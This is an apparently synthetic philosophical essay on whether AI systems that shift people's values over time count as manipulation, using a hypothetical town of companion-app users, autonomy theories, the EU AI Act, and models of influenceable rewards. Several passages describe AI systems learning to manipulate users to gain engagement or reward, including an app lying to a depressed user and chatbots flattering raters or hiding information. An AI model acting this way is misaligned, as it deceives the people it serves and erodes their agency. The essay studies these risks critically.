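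Klenk himself thinks manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. *Rethinking Manipulation* calls this "indifference" instead, because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. We can test for it by asking whether the designers would have sent the same messages even if the messages had given users no reasons at all. If the company picks whichever messages keep people talking longest, it manipulates the woman, even if it does so openly and its staff sincerely love solitude.

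This definition is broad. If the app played the sound of rain to help the woman fall asleep, that would be manipulation, because nobody chose the sound to reveal reasons to her. Klenk accepts that much selling and some parenting would count, and says that manipulation isn't always wrong. The definition may also miss cases where someone does care about giving reasons but gives only one side. For example, a company could require every message to give the user a genuine reason, but only ever give reasons for staying in, such as a study on sleep one evening and the price of taxis the next. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar trick, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real plane crashes. Two years of such one-sided messages could change the woman's values more than a guilt trip would.

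### When nobody meant to do it

All of these definitions involve someone trying to influence someone else. There might be no such person, and no single identifiable act, behind the town's change. Companion apps, films in which people confide in machines, and friends who have got out of the habit of ringing could all have contributed, without anyone wanting fewer residents to take their dilemmas to other people. Colburn's idea of covert influence could still apply, but it is an account of compromised autonomy rather than of manipulation.

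Klenk's definition comes closest to fitting, because indifference is much more common than plotting. But it still requires the manipulator to aim at something, and the company may aim only at longer conversations. In that case, the company manipulates the woman into opening the app, and the change in her values is a side effect. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron has a looser standard, under which manipulators need not be aware that they intend to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

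Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that learn to manipulate people even though their designers never meant them to. They describe manipulation using four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. This can happen even when the designers chose a reward that sounds harmless, such as minutes of use.

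Suppose the woman uses the app for 20 minutes a day. It then starts encouraging her to stay in, which annoys her, and for 60 days she uses it for only 10 minutes a day. After that she has come to prefer her own company, and uses it for 60 minutes a day. Compared with leaving her alone, the app loses 600 minutes during the first 60 days and then gains 40 minutes a day, so it breaks even on day 75. A system that maximised use over a month would do better to leave her values alone, but one that maximised use over a year would gain about 11,600 minutes, or 193 hours, by changing them.

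This is why Carroll and colleagues worry about systems that optimise for long-term measures. They report that several platforms seemed to be considering this, partly to reduce clickbait, and point out that it would create opportunities for slower manipulation that is harder to detect. A system might not need to plan ahead to do this. If a company keeps retraining its app and keeps whichever version makes the most money, it may end up with one that changes people over several years, although each version was trained only on short-term results. An AI can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating its training text, which includes novels with manipulative characters.

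A system may have an incentive and not act on it. For example, the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not noticeably favour disempowering answers. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible. One way to look for intent, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change the consequences of a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose solitude no longer led users to spend more time on an app. If the system then stopped encouraging solitude, this would suggest that it had been doing so to gain the extra time.

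Covertness and harm are hard to measure too. Asking the woman whether the app influenced her may prompt her to say yes, and the designers may not understand what it is doing. To call the change harmful, we have to judge whether she is worse off than she would have been without the app. Some researchers have tried to avoid this judgement by treating any intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would also cover a program that chooses maths exercises to improve a student's understanding, since it is meant to change what the student believes.

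### What we lose without a manipulator

We could drop the requirement for an agent and say that a culture manipulates its members. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests a smaller change, which is to ask whether an influence is accidental rather than whether someone intended it. If an app encourages solitude because solitary users stay longer, its influence is not accidental, since that reason explains why it has this effect and not another. The influence of the film that made confiding in machines look normal may be accidental.

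If we counted accidental influences, "manipulation" would lose much of its use, because we normally use the word to identify someone to blame and something they could stop doing. Everyone's values have causes they know little about, including their birth order and the street they grew up on, and nobody calls these influences manipulation. In debates about free will, philosophers use "global manipulation" to mean reprogramming most of a person's mental states by some drastic method such as brainwashing. Twenty years of ordinary life can change a person as much as that, but we usually regard the change as part of growing older.

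It seems that value drift can be bad without being manipulation. But a company whose AI changes people's values can't defend itself by pointing out that culture shapes everyone anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges (small changes to how options are presented) with an example. Passengers on a crowded train are bound to bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival off just before the doors close.

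A company may also become a manipulator without changing its product. When it launches the app, it might not know that users are becoming more solitary. If its researchers then discover this, and it carries on because the effect is profitable, it is at least reckless in Baron's sense. This gives companies a reason not to investigate. Carroll and colleagues note that proof of manipulation would probably damage a company that published it, and that outside researchers can rarely access the systems.

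### Which changes would people permit?

Even when an agent causes them, most changes to people's preferences are not manipulation. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. They don't define the boundaries precisely, but they suggest consulting people's "preference-change preferences", meaning their preferences about how their preferences form. Someone may be glad to acquire a taste for opera by listening to it, but object to acquiring it by hypnosis.

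In Franklin and colleagues' framework, behaviour can create preferences as well as express them. If the woman spends more evenings at home because the app is fun, she may come to like being at home, which is a preference change whether or not anyone planned it. The change would probably be permissible if she had moved to a remote village and asked the app to help her enjoy living alone. If the app hid her friends' messages, it would be manipulation. The case is hard when she didn't ask for the change and nobody deceived her.

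We could judge the app's methods by whether she would have accepted them before she started using it. Her answer after two years would be less useful, because people's views about acceptable influence can change too. Someone who has used a companion app since childhood may see nothing odd in letting it decide which of her friends are worth keeping.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems regardless of what their users think of them. Article 5(1)(a), which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes in part, covers systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The system must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed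 decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

The 2021 draft, as Franklin and colleagues quote it, mentioned only subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the final version added manipulative and deceptive techniques after amendments from the European Parliament. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the prohibitions, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes these guidelines as non-binding. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines break each ban into conditions, and a system is prohibited only if it meets all of them.

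The ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. This makes the word "purposefully" puzzling. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discussed the draft, suggested looking for the purpose in the system itself, by asking whether its behaviour systematically serves an objective or happened by chance. On this reading, the law could cover an app that learned to isolate its users without its designers' knowledge, which most philosophical definitions of manipulation would not easily cover.

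The ban works best for single episodes. Suppose the woman is seriously depressed, and one night the app falsely tells her that her brother is tired of looking after her. She cancels the lift he had offered her to a hospital appointment, and her condition becomes dangerous. A court could identify the deceptive message, the decision she would not otherwise have made and the harm that followed.

If she instead comes to prefer solitude gradually, over two years, each condition is harder to meet. The app may have sent her thousands of friendly, accurate messages, none of them deceptive. The law accepts an effect in place of an objective, but only if the system also used a banned technique. She has made hundreds of small decisions to stay in, and by the second year she makes them with full information and for reasons she agrees with. Comparing users with similar non-users might show that the app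 had changed its users as a group, even if nobody could prove that it had changed her.

Harm can build up slowly and still be significant. If the woman became ill from isolation, a doctor could testify to it, but if she is healthy and says she has never been happier, a court could find harm only by deciding that losing interest in her friends was harmful in itself. The ban also covers harm to other people, and her brother may have lost something too, but a sister ringing less often is unlikely to count as significant harm.

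The law also applies to each system separately. If ten companies' apps caused the town's 30-point fall in equal parts, each would account for three points over twenty years. Each company could then argue, perhaps correctly, that its app had not materially distorted anybody's behaviour.

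## How can a change in values be told from a loss of agency?

Whether or not anyone manipulated the town's residents, they may have changed their minds about whom to confide in, as people change their minds about religion or where to live. Or they may have lost agency, the capacity to form judgements, revise them and act on them effectively. Either can happen without the other, so there are four possible cases.

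| | People can still form, revise and act on their values with effect | People can no longer do so |
|---|---|---|
| **Values are the same** | A woman takes her troubles to her brother, as she always has, and he still picks up the phone. | A woman still wants to talk to people, but her friends have got out of the habit of listening, and the council closed the advice centre over her objections. |
| **Values have changed** | A man who used to confide in friends tries an AI and comes to value privacy above closeness. After some bad advice, he goes back to his friends for a month to compare. | A teenager has learned from a companion app to value solitude. She doesn't know how to ask a person for help, and nobody would have time for her if she did. |

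The woman who lost the advice centre is worse off although her values are the same. The man's values have changed, but he could change them back. A survey that measured only values would be misleading about both of them. It would also show no change in a hypothetical second town where 70% of residents say throughout the twenty years that they would take a dilemma to another person, while the share who could find anyone to listen falls from 70% to 40%.

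People who have lost influence but kept their values usually know what they are missing. It is harder to tell the man from the teenager, because both may say they are happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom from autonomy. Freedom concerns whether people can act and, on some accounts, whether they have the resources and power to make their desires effective. Autonomy concerns whether those desires are authentically theirs. The teenager has little freedom, but we also want to know whether her love of solitude is her own. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether a desire is authentic.

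### Wanting what you want

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed judging a desire by whether the person wants it to move her. His "unwilling addict" craves a drug but wants the craving to lose. When he takes the drug, he can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt). He has lost control of what he does without changing what he values. On this theory, a resident who keeps asking the AI although she wants to ring her brother is in the addict's position, but one who is glad to ask the AI is not. Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences.

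Both theories have trouble with Marilyn Friedman's obedient wife, whose upbringing taught her to wish she didn't mind washing the dishes. Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she acted on her dislike and tried to get rid of the wish. Colburn asks why higher-order attitudes should have any special authority. If we check the wish against a still higher preference, we have to check that preference too, and so on without end. Dworkin tried to stop the regress by requiring that nothing subvert the person's reflection, as hypnosis would, but he admitted he had no general account of which influences do this.

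The obedient wife's conflict at least gives her a chance to notice that something is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a harder case, Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife", who lets her husband choose her clothes, her guests and the city she lives in, and doesn't mind. Frankfurt later held that being satisfied with one's motives is enough for autonomy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quotes his description of this satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". The Deferential Wife would meet this standard, and so would almost anyone whose values had drifted slowly, because a slow change gives people little to resist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), the strictest theories of this kind imply that an addict who doesn't object to his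 addiction is autonomous, wherever his attitudes came from.

In later work, Friedman still gave endorsement some weight. She argued that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms she deeply cares about can be autonomous, though less so than if she rejected those norms. She also thought that coercion makes people's reflections a less reliable guide to what they care about. It seems sensible to treat the town's contented residents the same way, giving their endorsement some weight, but less if the influence that changed their habits also changed what they endorse.

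### Approving of how it happened

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) considers both how a person acquired a desire and what she thinks of it now. Under his conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

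This test works well for the woman whose companion app taught her to like solitude. If she had watched the company choose messages to keep her at home, she would probably have objected. It works less well when the change in values also changes how a person sees the process behind it. The philosopher Paul Benson describes a successful college student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that they determine her worth. That idea is so deeply ingrained, Benson argues, that she wouldn't have resisted its development even if she had been aware of it.

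Christman noted that conditioning could be so severe that someone still identifies with a preference after learning where it came from, and he meant his conditions on reflection to exclude such cases. But slow cultural change need not inhibit reflection, so the town's residents may reflect clearly and honestly while using standards that have changed.

*Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993), a reply to Mele, admits two more problems. What someone would have done in a hypothetical situation may depend on irrelevant accidents. She may also judge a trait differently from the process that produced it, as when someone loves being able to play the piano but hates how her old teacher taught her. Christman's 2009 version, quoted in *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012), deals with both problems to some extent. The person now imagines reflecting on the trait under a variety of conditions,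 knowing its history, and she is autonomous if she would not feel alienated from it. The pianist passes because she hates the lessons, not the playing. The app's user might also pass if she was furious with the company but still liked her quiet evenings.

Quante objects that Christman's condition excludes only people so deeply at odds with a trait that they can hardly present a settled sense of who they are. Few residents would be that conflicted about whom they ask for advice. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous unless there is a reason to question this. That presumption protects the residents from officials who think they know better, but slow drift might never produce an event that anyone could cite as a reason.

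### Pat and Paul

Mele prefers to ask whether a change bypassed the person's capacities to assess and control her own attitudes. In *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, De Marco (2021) uses two of Mele's characters to discuss whether a state may change offenders' brains without their consent. Pat was a mediocre father who felt guilty about it and spent years making himself a good one. Paul was a selfish father, and content to be one, until scientists copied Pat's values into him while he slept. Both men now borrow money to send a daughter to an expensive college, and both have thought about it and wholeheartedly approve. Most people would still say that Pat acted freely and Paul did not, even though only their histories differ.

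But bypassing is common. Poor digestion or a spike in blood sugar can affect a decision without involving the person's judgement, so philosophers who appeal to bypassing also require the change to be substantial. Mele's condition is stricter. A person does not act freely if he was responsible for his values, they had for years ruled out even wanting to act as he did, and very recent bypassing "suddenly and radically" transformed them. The change must also leave him unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other implanted values.

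Slow drift would fall outside this condition. If the residents' values changed over twenty years, the change in any one year may have been trivial, even if the total was as great as Paul's. Mele doesn't claim to cover every troubling case, so falling outside his condition doesn't mean the residents are free. Much of AI's influence may not bypass people's judgement anyway. When an AI wins an argument by making more claims than its opponent, the listener is using her judgement, perhaps badly. Biased autocomplete that influences people without their noticing comes closer to bypassing it.

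Other philosophers add that the person must have had a fair opportunity to evaluate the new attitude. The residents had twenty years. But De Marco points out that Paul also had a morning to evaluate his, which didn't help because the values he used to evaluate it were implanted too. De Marco calls cases like Paul's the "hard cases" and says that no theory of bypassing has fully solved them. He contrasts Paul with Judith, who wakes up with an implanted urge to punch her friend. Nothing else about her has changed, so she can examine the urge and reject it.

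Mele suggests how someone like Paul could eventually make the new values his own. Suppose Paul had always valued his own happiness above everything, and the scientists didn't change this. After a year, he finds that his children make him happier than anything else has, and he embraces his new values for that reason. This suggests looking for values that the town's change did not affect. If residents have always cared about being understood, and find that they are better understood now, their approval rests on a value they held before the change. If every standard they could appeal to has changed as well, their case is hard to judge.

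### Steering the change

In her 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to cause both kinds. In her view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it gained power, even if it makes bad decisions. She provisionally judges legitimacy by the degree of self-determination, which includes whether the person could slow, stop or redirect the change while it was happening.

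Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommendation system keeps suggesting jazz videos, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Finley could have stopped watching at any time, but had no earlier sense of what there was to love about jazz, and the company that built the system wanted Finley to keep watching. Most of the town's residents probably resemble Finley.

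One reader of her posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, objected that people take on the values of every new social group they join, at first as a pretence and then sincerely, and that this is usually fine. Ammann can accept this, since people can leave most groups, but it means that much of ordinary life belongs in the same category as Finley's case. Another reader thought that an irreversible change could still be acceptable, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann saw the appeal, but preferred a rule that sometimes forbids good changes to one that risks allowing much worse ones. She would even refuse to press a button that made everyone peaceful, unless it somehow let people back out.

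The most important objection for slow drift is that people can keep control over how their values change but gradually lose the wish to use it. Suppose Gandhi is offered pills that each make him one percentage point more like a murderer and earn him $1 million. He takes one, because a 1% murderer is still nearly Gandhi and the money could do a lot of good. The pill makes him slightly more willing to take the next. After fifty pills, he has $50 million and is halfway to being a murderer. He chose to take every pill and could have stopped after any of them, so he seems to have had as much control as Ammann requires.

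### Changes nobody can assess beforehand

Before taking the first pill, Gandhi could have asked whether he would approve of the man who had taken fifty. That test works in his case, but applied generally it would rule out many changes that people are later glad of. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies "transformative experiences", such as becoming a parent. Someone who has never had a child cannot know what it will be like for her, and having one may change what she cares about, so a choice that looks irrational by her old values may look obviously right by her new ones. If the town's residents could not have judged in advance what it would be like to confide in an AI, that doesn't count against the change.

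Agnes Callard argues that some of these changes can be rational. In what she calls "aspiration", people work towards a value they can only partly grasp. They act on "proleptic reasons", which rest on an early and indirect sense that something is good. Daniel had such a reason to sit through concerts that bored him. Aspiration differs from drift because the person is trying to learn to value something and can notice whether she is making progress.

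But a change can be good without being aspirational. Many people become parents by accident and come to love the child, or move somewhere for work and come to love the place. They didn't foresee this love, but nobody thinks it is less their own. So if the residents never aspired to confide in an AI, that shows only that they lack the best defence of a change in values.

### Whether a judgement is inauthentic

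Pat and Paul show why it is hard to detect the "inauthentic" value judgements that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude. The two fathers have the same values when they make their decision, give the same reasons and approve of themselves equally. An interviewer who met them then could not tell which of them the scientists had altered by asking about their present values.

Judith's urge can be detected because it clashes with the rest of what she wants. Such a clash is evidence that a judgement is inauthentic, and an observer can see it without a baseline of the person's earlier values. This kind of clash explains why some of Claude's users almost immediately regretted messages they had sent. When most of a person's values have changed together, there is no clash, so an observer needs to know either what the person valued before or how the change happened.

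An earlier record can show that someone has changed, but to call the change inauthentic we must also know something about how it happened. Records of Pat and Paul from ten years ago would show two bad fathers, and records of Daniel and Elsa would show two people who didn't care for jazz. Nobody knows how the change happened for the town as a whole, so anyone who calls the residents' new values inauthentic is guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy gives another reason for caution. Any plausible account of basic autonomy should include most adults, because we deny people a say in their own lives when we decide that they lack autonomy.

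### Could they still change course?

These criteria all concern a person's values and where they came from, whereas Kulveit and colleagues were concerned with how much influence people have over social systems. We can turn that concern into a test, though they do not propose it and it is not an established criterion. The test is whether the residents, if they came to want something else, could find out what the alternatives are like, say what they wanted, leave the arrangement, and change the outcome for the town.

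To find out, residents need to meet people who live differently or try another way of life themselves, and they need a source of information other than the AI they might want to leave. Diana Meyers, another philosopher of autonomy, describes education programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting. One invited them to imagine the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture, which helped them understand an alternative without requiring them to choose it.

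To object, residents need a way to complain to someone with the power to act. Leaving takes more than cancelling a subscription, because a resident who cancels still needs someone to talk to. Suppose she has three close friends, and the chance that each would be willing to hear about her divorce equals the share of residents who take their own dilemmas to people. If that share is 70%, the chance that none of the three would listen is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If it is 40%, the chance rises to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. (Residents who like talking to people probably befriend each other, so the real figure for her might be lower.) To change the outcome, residents would have to be able to reopen the advice centre if enough of them acted together, and the town would still need people who were good at giving advice.

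The test of continuing influence resembles some philosophical accounts of autonomy. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must have actual power over the important choices in her life, so a contented slave is not autonomous. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, looks for autonomy in a person's past, present and future without restricting what she may value. The test doesn't restrict values either, so a town that had come to prefer AI advisers, arranged marriages or silence could pass it.

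The council also wouldn't need to wait for residents to change their minds, because 40% already want something different from the majority. It could find out how many of that 40% tried and failed to talk to a person this year. It could ask some of the majority to try cancelling their apps, or pay a random group to spend three months taking their dilemmas to people. But it would need a comparison with the past, because a lack of influence now is a loss only if residents used to have more. No single resident could ever have changed how the whole town confides, even when the figure was 70%.

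The test's main weakness is that it can miss a population that could object but never will. Gandhi would pass it after forty-nine pills. He knows what he used to be like, he can say that he wants to stop, and he could stop if he wanted to, but he doesn't want to. Similarly, a woman who is terrified of dogs could stroke one if she wanted to, but that ability means little if nothing could ever make her want to. If AI shaped people's values so thoroughly that nobody wished for anything else, every way out could remain available and go unused. Sahoo worries most about this situation.

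We could also ask whether anything could still change the residents' minds. The council could look at the people it paid to confide in others for three months. If some of them switched back to confiding in people, as some of the Beijing students took up foreign news, the residents could still revise their values. If none did, the experiment could not show whether they had become unable to revise their values or had compared the alternatives fairly and preferred the AI.

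### Three residents

The criteria disagree about particular people in the town.

| | The woman whose companion app changed her | The teenager who has never confided in a person | The woman who can't find a listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorsement** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **Approval of the history** | Fails if the company's methods would appal her | Probably passes | Passes |
| **No bypassing** | Unclear, because the change was slow | Unclear, because she had no settled values to override | Passes |
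| **Self-determination** | Doubtful | Doubtful | Does not apply, as her values have not changed |
| **Continuing influence** | Passes if she can cancel and her friends still ring | Fails | Fails |

The woman who can't find a listener has lost more influence than most people, but no criterion based only on her values would detect that loss. If the woman with the companion app can cancel it and her friends still call, she has kept her influence, and we have to look at the history to see that the company wronged her. Endorsement, which satisfaction surveys measure, would not identify any of the three.

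Most of the majority who approve of how things are fit none of these descriptions. They changed slowly, along with their neighbours, and no company set out to change them. They endorse their habits, and few would be appalled to learn how they acquired them. Examining how their values formed therefore gives no clear answer, and records good enough to give a clearer one probably don't exist. It is easier to investigate how much influence residents still have. If the 40% who prefer people can still find them without much trouble, and a campaign to reopen the advice centre could succeed, the majority have probably changed their minds in a way they could reverse. If the 40% are giving up because nobody has time to listen, the town is losing agency as well, including for people in the majority who may one day want to go back.

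## Should a change be judged by the values before it or after it?

The town's residents may want to know whether the change was an improvement, even if they could reverse it. It was a decline by the standards most of them held twenty years ago, but not by today's. Anyone who trains an AI to satisfy people faces the same question, because they have to decide whether to count the preferences people have at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

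### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores each step an AI takes, and the AI looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected total reward. In this model, the reward function can change, and the AI's actions can change it. The person in the model has a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and each state has its own reward function. Any of these functions can score any step, including steps when the person was in a different state. The model can therefore represent someone who enjoys being manipulated today but would have been appalled by it yesterday.

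They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person might come to have. In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. Bob's original reward function gives each showing -100 points, and the one he has after changing gives it +100. The situation is ambiguous because the original function favours never showing him the theories and the new one favours always showing them.

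Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. The first showing costs 100 points because he is still his old self, and every later one earns 100. Over H steps, always influencing him totals

-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100(H - 2)

In another example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, doing nothing earns 10 points a step by the original standard. With that figure, two steps of influence earn 0 points and two steps of inaction earn 20, so the AI leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and inaction 30, so it converts him. (If doing nothing earned 0, influence would still pay as soon as H was more than 2.)

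Bob's objection counts only once, while the benefits of ignoring it continue to add up. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a person with two possible sets of values who cannot return from the new set to the old one. If she can give higher average scores after the change than she ever could without it, changing her values is the best policy over a long enough period, however strongly she objects at first.

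Even if the original Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, letting him give a score much lower than -100 to block the change wouldn't settle the matter. The converted Bob could likewise raise his score until the change went through, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Adding up scores can favor influencing a person even if she would rather be left alone both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, a person's original standard gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while her changed standard gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. This might be a good reason to influence her if the points measured happiness, but in the model they represent whatever an AI has learned from a person's evaluations, and people don't necessarily use the same scale before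 and after a change.

### Eight ways to keep score

An alternative is to judge every change by the values Bob has when the AI first meets him. If the AI met him before he had seen any conspiracy theories, it would leave him alone. If it met him afterwards, it would keep showing them to him, and if he stopped believing them, it would convert him again over his objections. Retraining the AI on his current views might not help, because once converted, he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

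Judging by initial values can also mean endorsing a change that the person will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. If his AI assistant pushed him to become one, he would dislike the life. By his initial values, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is.

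Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all.

| Rule | Whose values count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | The person's values at each moment | Converts Bob if there are more than two steps |
| **Final** | The values he ends up with | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| **Initial** | The values he starts with | Locks in those values, or makes the poet miserable |
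| **Natural shifts** | The values he would have had at each moment without the AI | Can't aim for anything better than those values, and still makes the poet miserable |
| **Constrained real-time** | His values at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Does nothing in most of the examples |
| **Myopic** | His values now, looking only one step ahead | Serves clickbait that leaves him disillusioned later |
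| **Privileged** | One set of values that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push him away from those values |
| **Unambiguous desirability** | Every set of values he might come to have | Often allows nothing but inaction |

They conclude that each rule either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too risk-averse to be very useful. The examples are tiny, but one counterexample is enough to show that a rule can fail.

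The last rule is the most cautious about disagreement. The AI may follow a policy only if every set of values the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which any alternative that rates higher by one set of values rates lower by another. This works for a person called Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor might come to prefer either career but would rank staying stuck last in both cases, so the AI may encourage either. In the town, though, the AI could not encourage fewer conversations between friends if some residents would always see that as a loss, even if others would come to welcome it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

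Companies already use some of these rules without choosing them as theories of value. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time approximates the real-time rule, since people click based on what they want at that moment. Chatbot developers often train on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles the final rule. A chatbot can then get high ratings by flattering its raters or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

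### The same numbers with another story

In the mathematically identical example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at -100. Once energised, she rates it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she won't feel like it.

Many people who would protect Bob from the AI would let it nudge Diana, though some wouldn't, and Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging her might be paternalistic. But a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana the same way. If we think the AI may nudge Diana but not Bob, any such rule will be wrong about one of them.

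We could object that the model must have left something out, which its designers should add. Carroll and colleagues reply that including everything relevant would be very hard, but we can identify some of what is missing. Bob's new values probably depend on false beliefs, while Diana can be right about what exercise does for her. She may also have chosen the trainer for this purpose, which matters if self-determination makes a change legitimate.

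*Constructive Alignment* includes a condition that an AI not be expected to increase the factual error in any belief that shapes a person's preferences. The conspiracy theories would fail this condition, while the nudges could pass. But the condition covers only factual error, not moral disagreement, so it wouldn't stop a companion app from teaching a woman to prefer solitude by sending her thousands of accurate messages.

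Another response is to stop using preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are too changeable and too dependent on context to guide an AI with a broad role. It proposes that the AI instead follow standards for a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant presumably doesn't feed a man conspiracy theories just because he has come to like them. But the standards would depend on the negotiators' values, which can also change. Twenty years ago, the town's residents might have wanted an assistant to suggest ringing a friend before it gave advice about a divorce, whereas today's residents might find that intrusive.

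### Limiting how far people move

We could also limit the size of the change without deciding whether it is good. *Constructive Alignment* proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under an AI's policy with her expected preferences under some baseline policy. One limit applies to the gap at any moment, and another to the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

Suppose again that the town's figure would have fallen only to 60% without AI, so AI accounts for 20 points of the fall over twenty years, or one point a year. A regulator who allowed AI to move the figure by up to two points in any year would never object. If the regulator instead limited the total gap from the baseline to two points, AI would break the limit in the third year. If the regulator limited the sum of the yearly gaps to 20, AI would break the limit in the sixth year, when the sum reaches 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 =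 21.

A limit on the change from one year to the next misses slow drift, which a limit on the total change would catch. The paper describes its limit on the gap at each moment as a limit on speed, but the formula measures distance from the baseline rather than from the previous step, so it would also catch slow drift. If a regulator replaced the baseline each year with residents' current preferences, however, the formula would measure only the change since the last update and would miss slow drift again.

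Adding up the gaps counts a difference again every year it lasts, so an AI that moved the figure by one point in the first year and never moved it again would still use up a budget of 20 in twenty years. The formula also compares averages, so it might show no gap for an AI that was equally likely to make someone more religious or less religious, even though the AI would certainly change her.

Choosing the baseline is still a value judgement. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing with minimal intervention in some settings, but with a human tutor in education, where the point is to change the student. It also warns that no intervention is a poor baseline when people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If a man would otherwise go on drinking, an AI that helps him stop moves him a long way from that baseline. In the town, someone who thinks the old ways were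 better will want to compare with the original 70%, whatever would have happened without AI. Better statistics would help us estimate the 60% figure, but not decide which comparison we should care about.

### Can everyone be wrong?

If almost everybody in the town is content, could they still be mistaken about what they value? Philosophers' answers depend on what they think makes a moral judgement true.

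Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If friends owe each other a hearing in times of trouble, they still owe it after everyone has stopped thinking so. A contented town can be wrong about this, but so could the town of twenty years ago. Realism doesn't favour the earlier values because they are earlier, and it doesn't provide a way to find out which town was right. People usually test moral claims against their considered judgements, which culture also helps to form. A realist can therefore take the reflexivity problem very seriously without being able to solve it. She may also think that there are moral facts about what people owe each other when someone asks for advice, but none about whom to ask.

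According to moral relativists, a judgement is true or false relative to some set of standards, often those of a society. On this view, the change was bad by the old town's standards and is fine by the new town's, and there is no further question about which judgement is correct. The older residents can still condemn the change, but they can't say that the younger ones have missed something. Relativism does leave some room for error. If the town's current standards require people to look after their brothers, residents who wrongly assume that their brothers are all right are failing by those standards.

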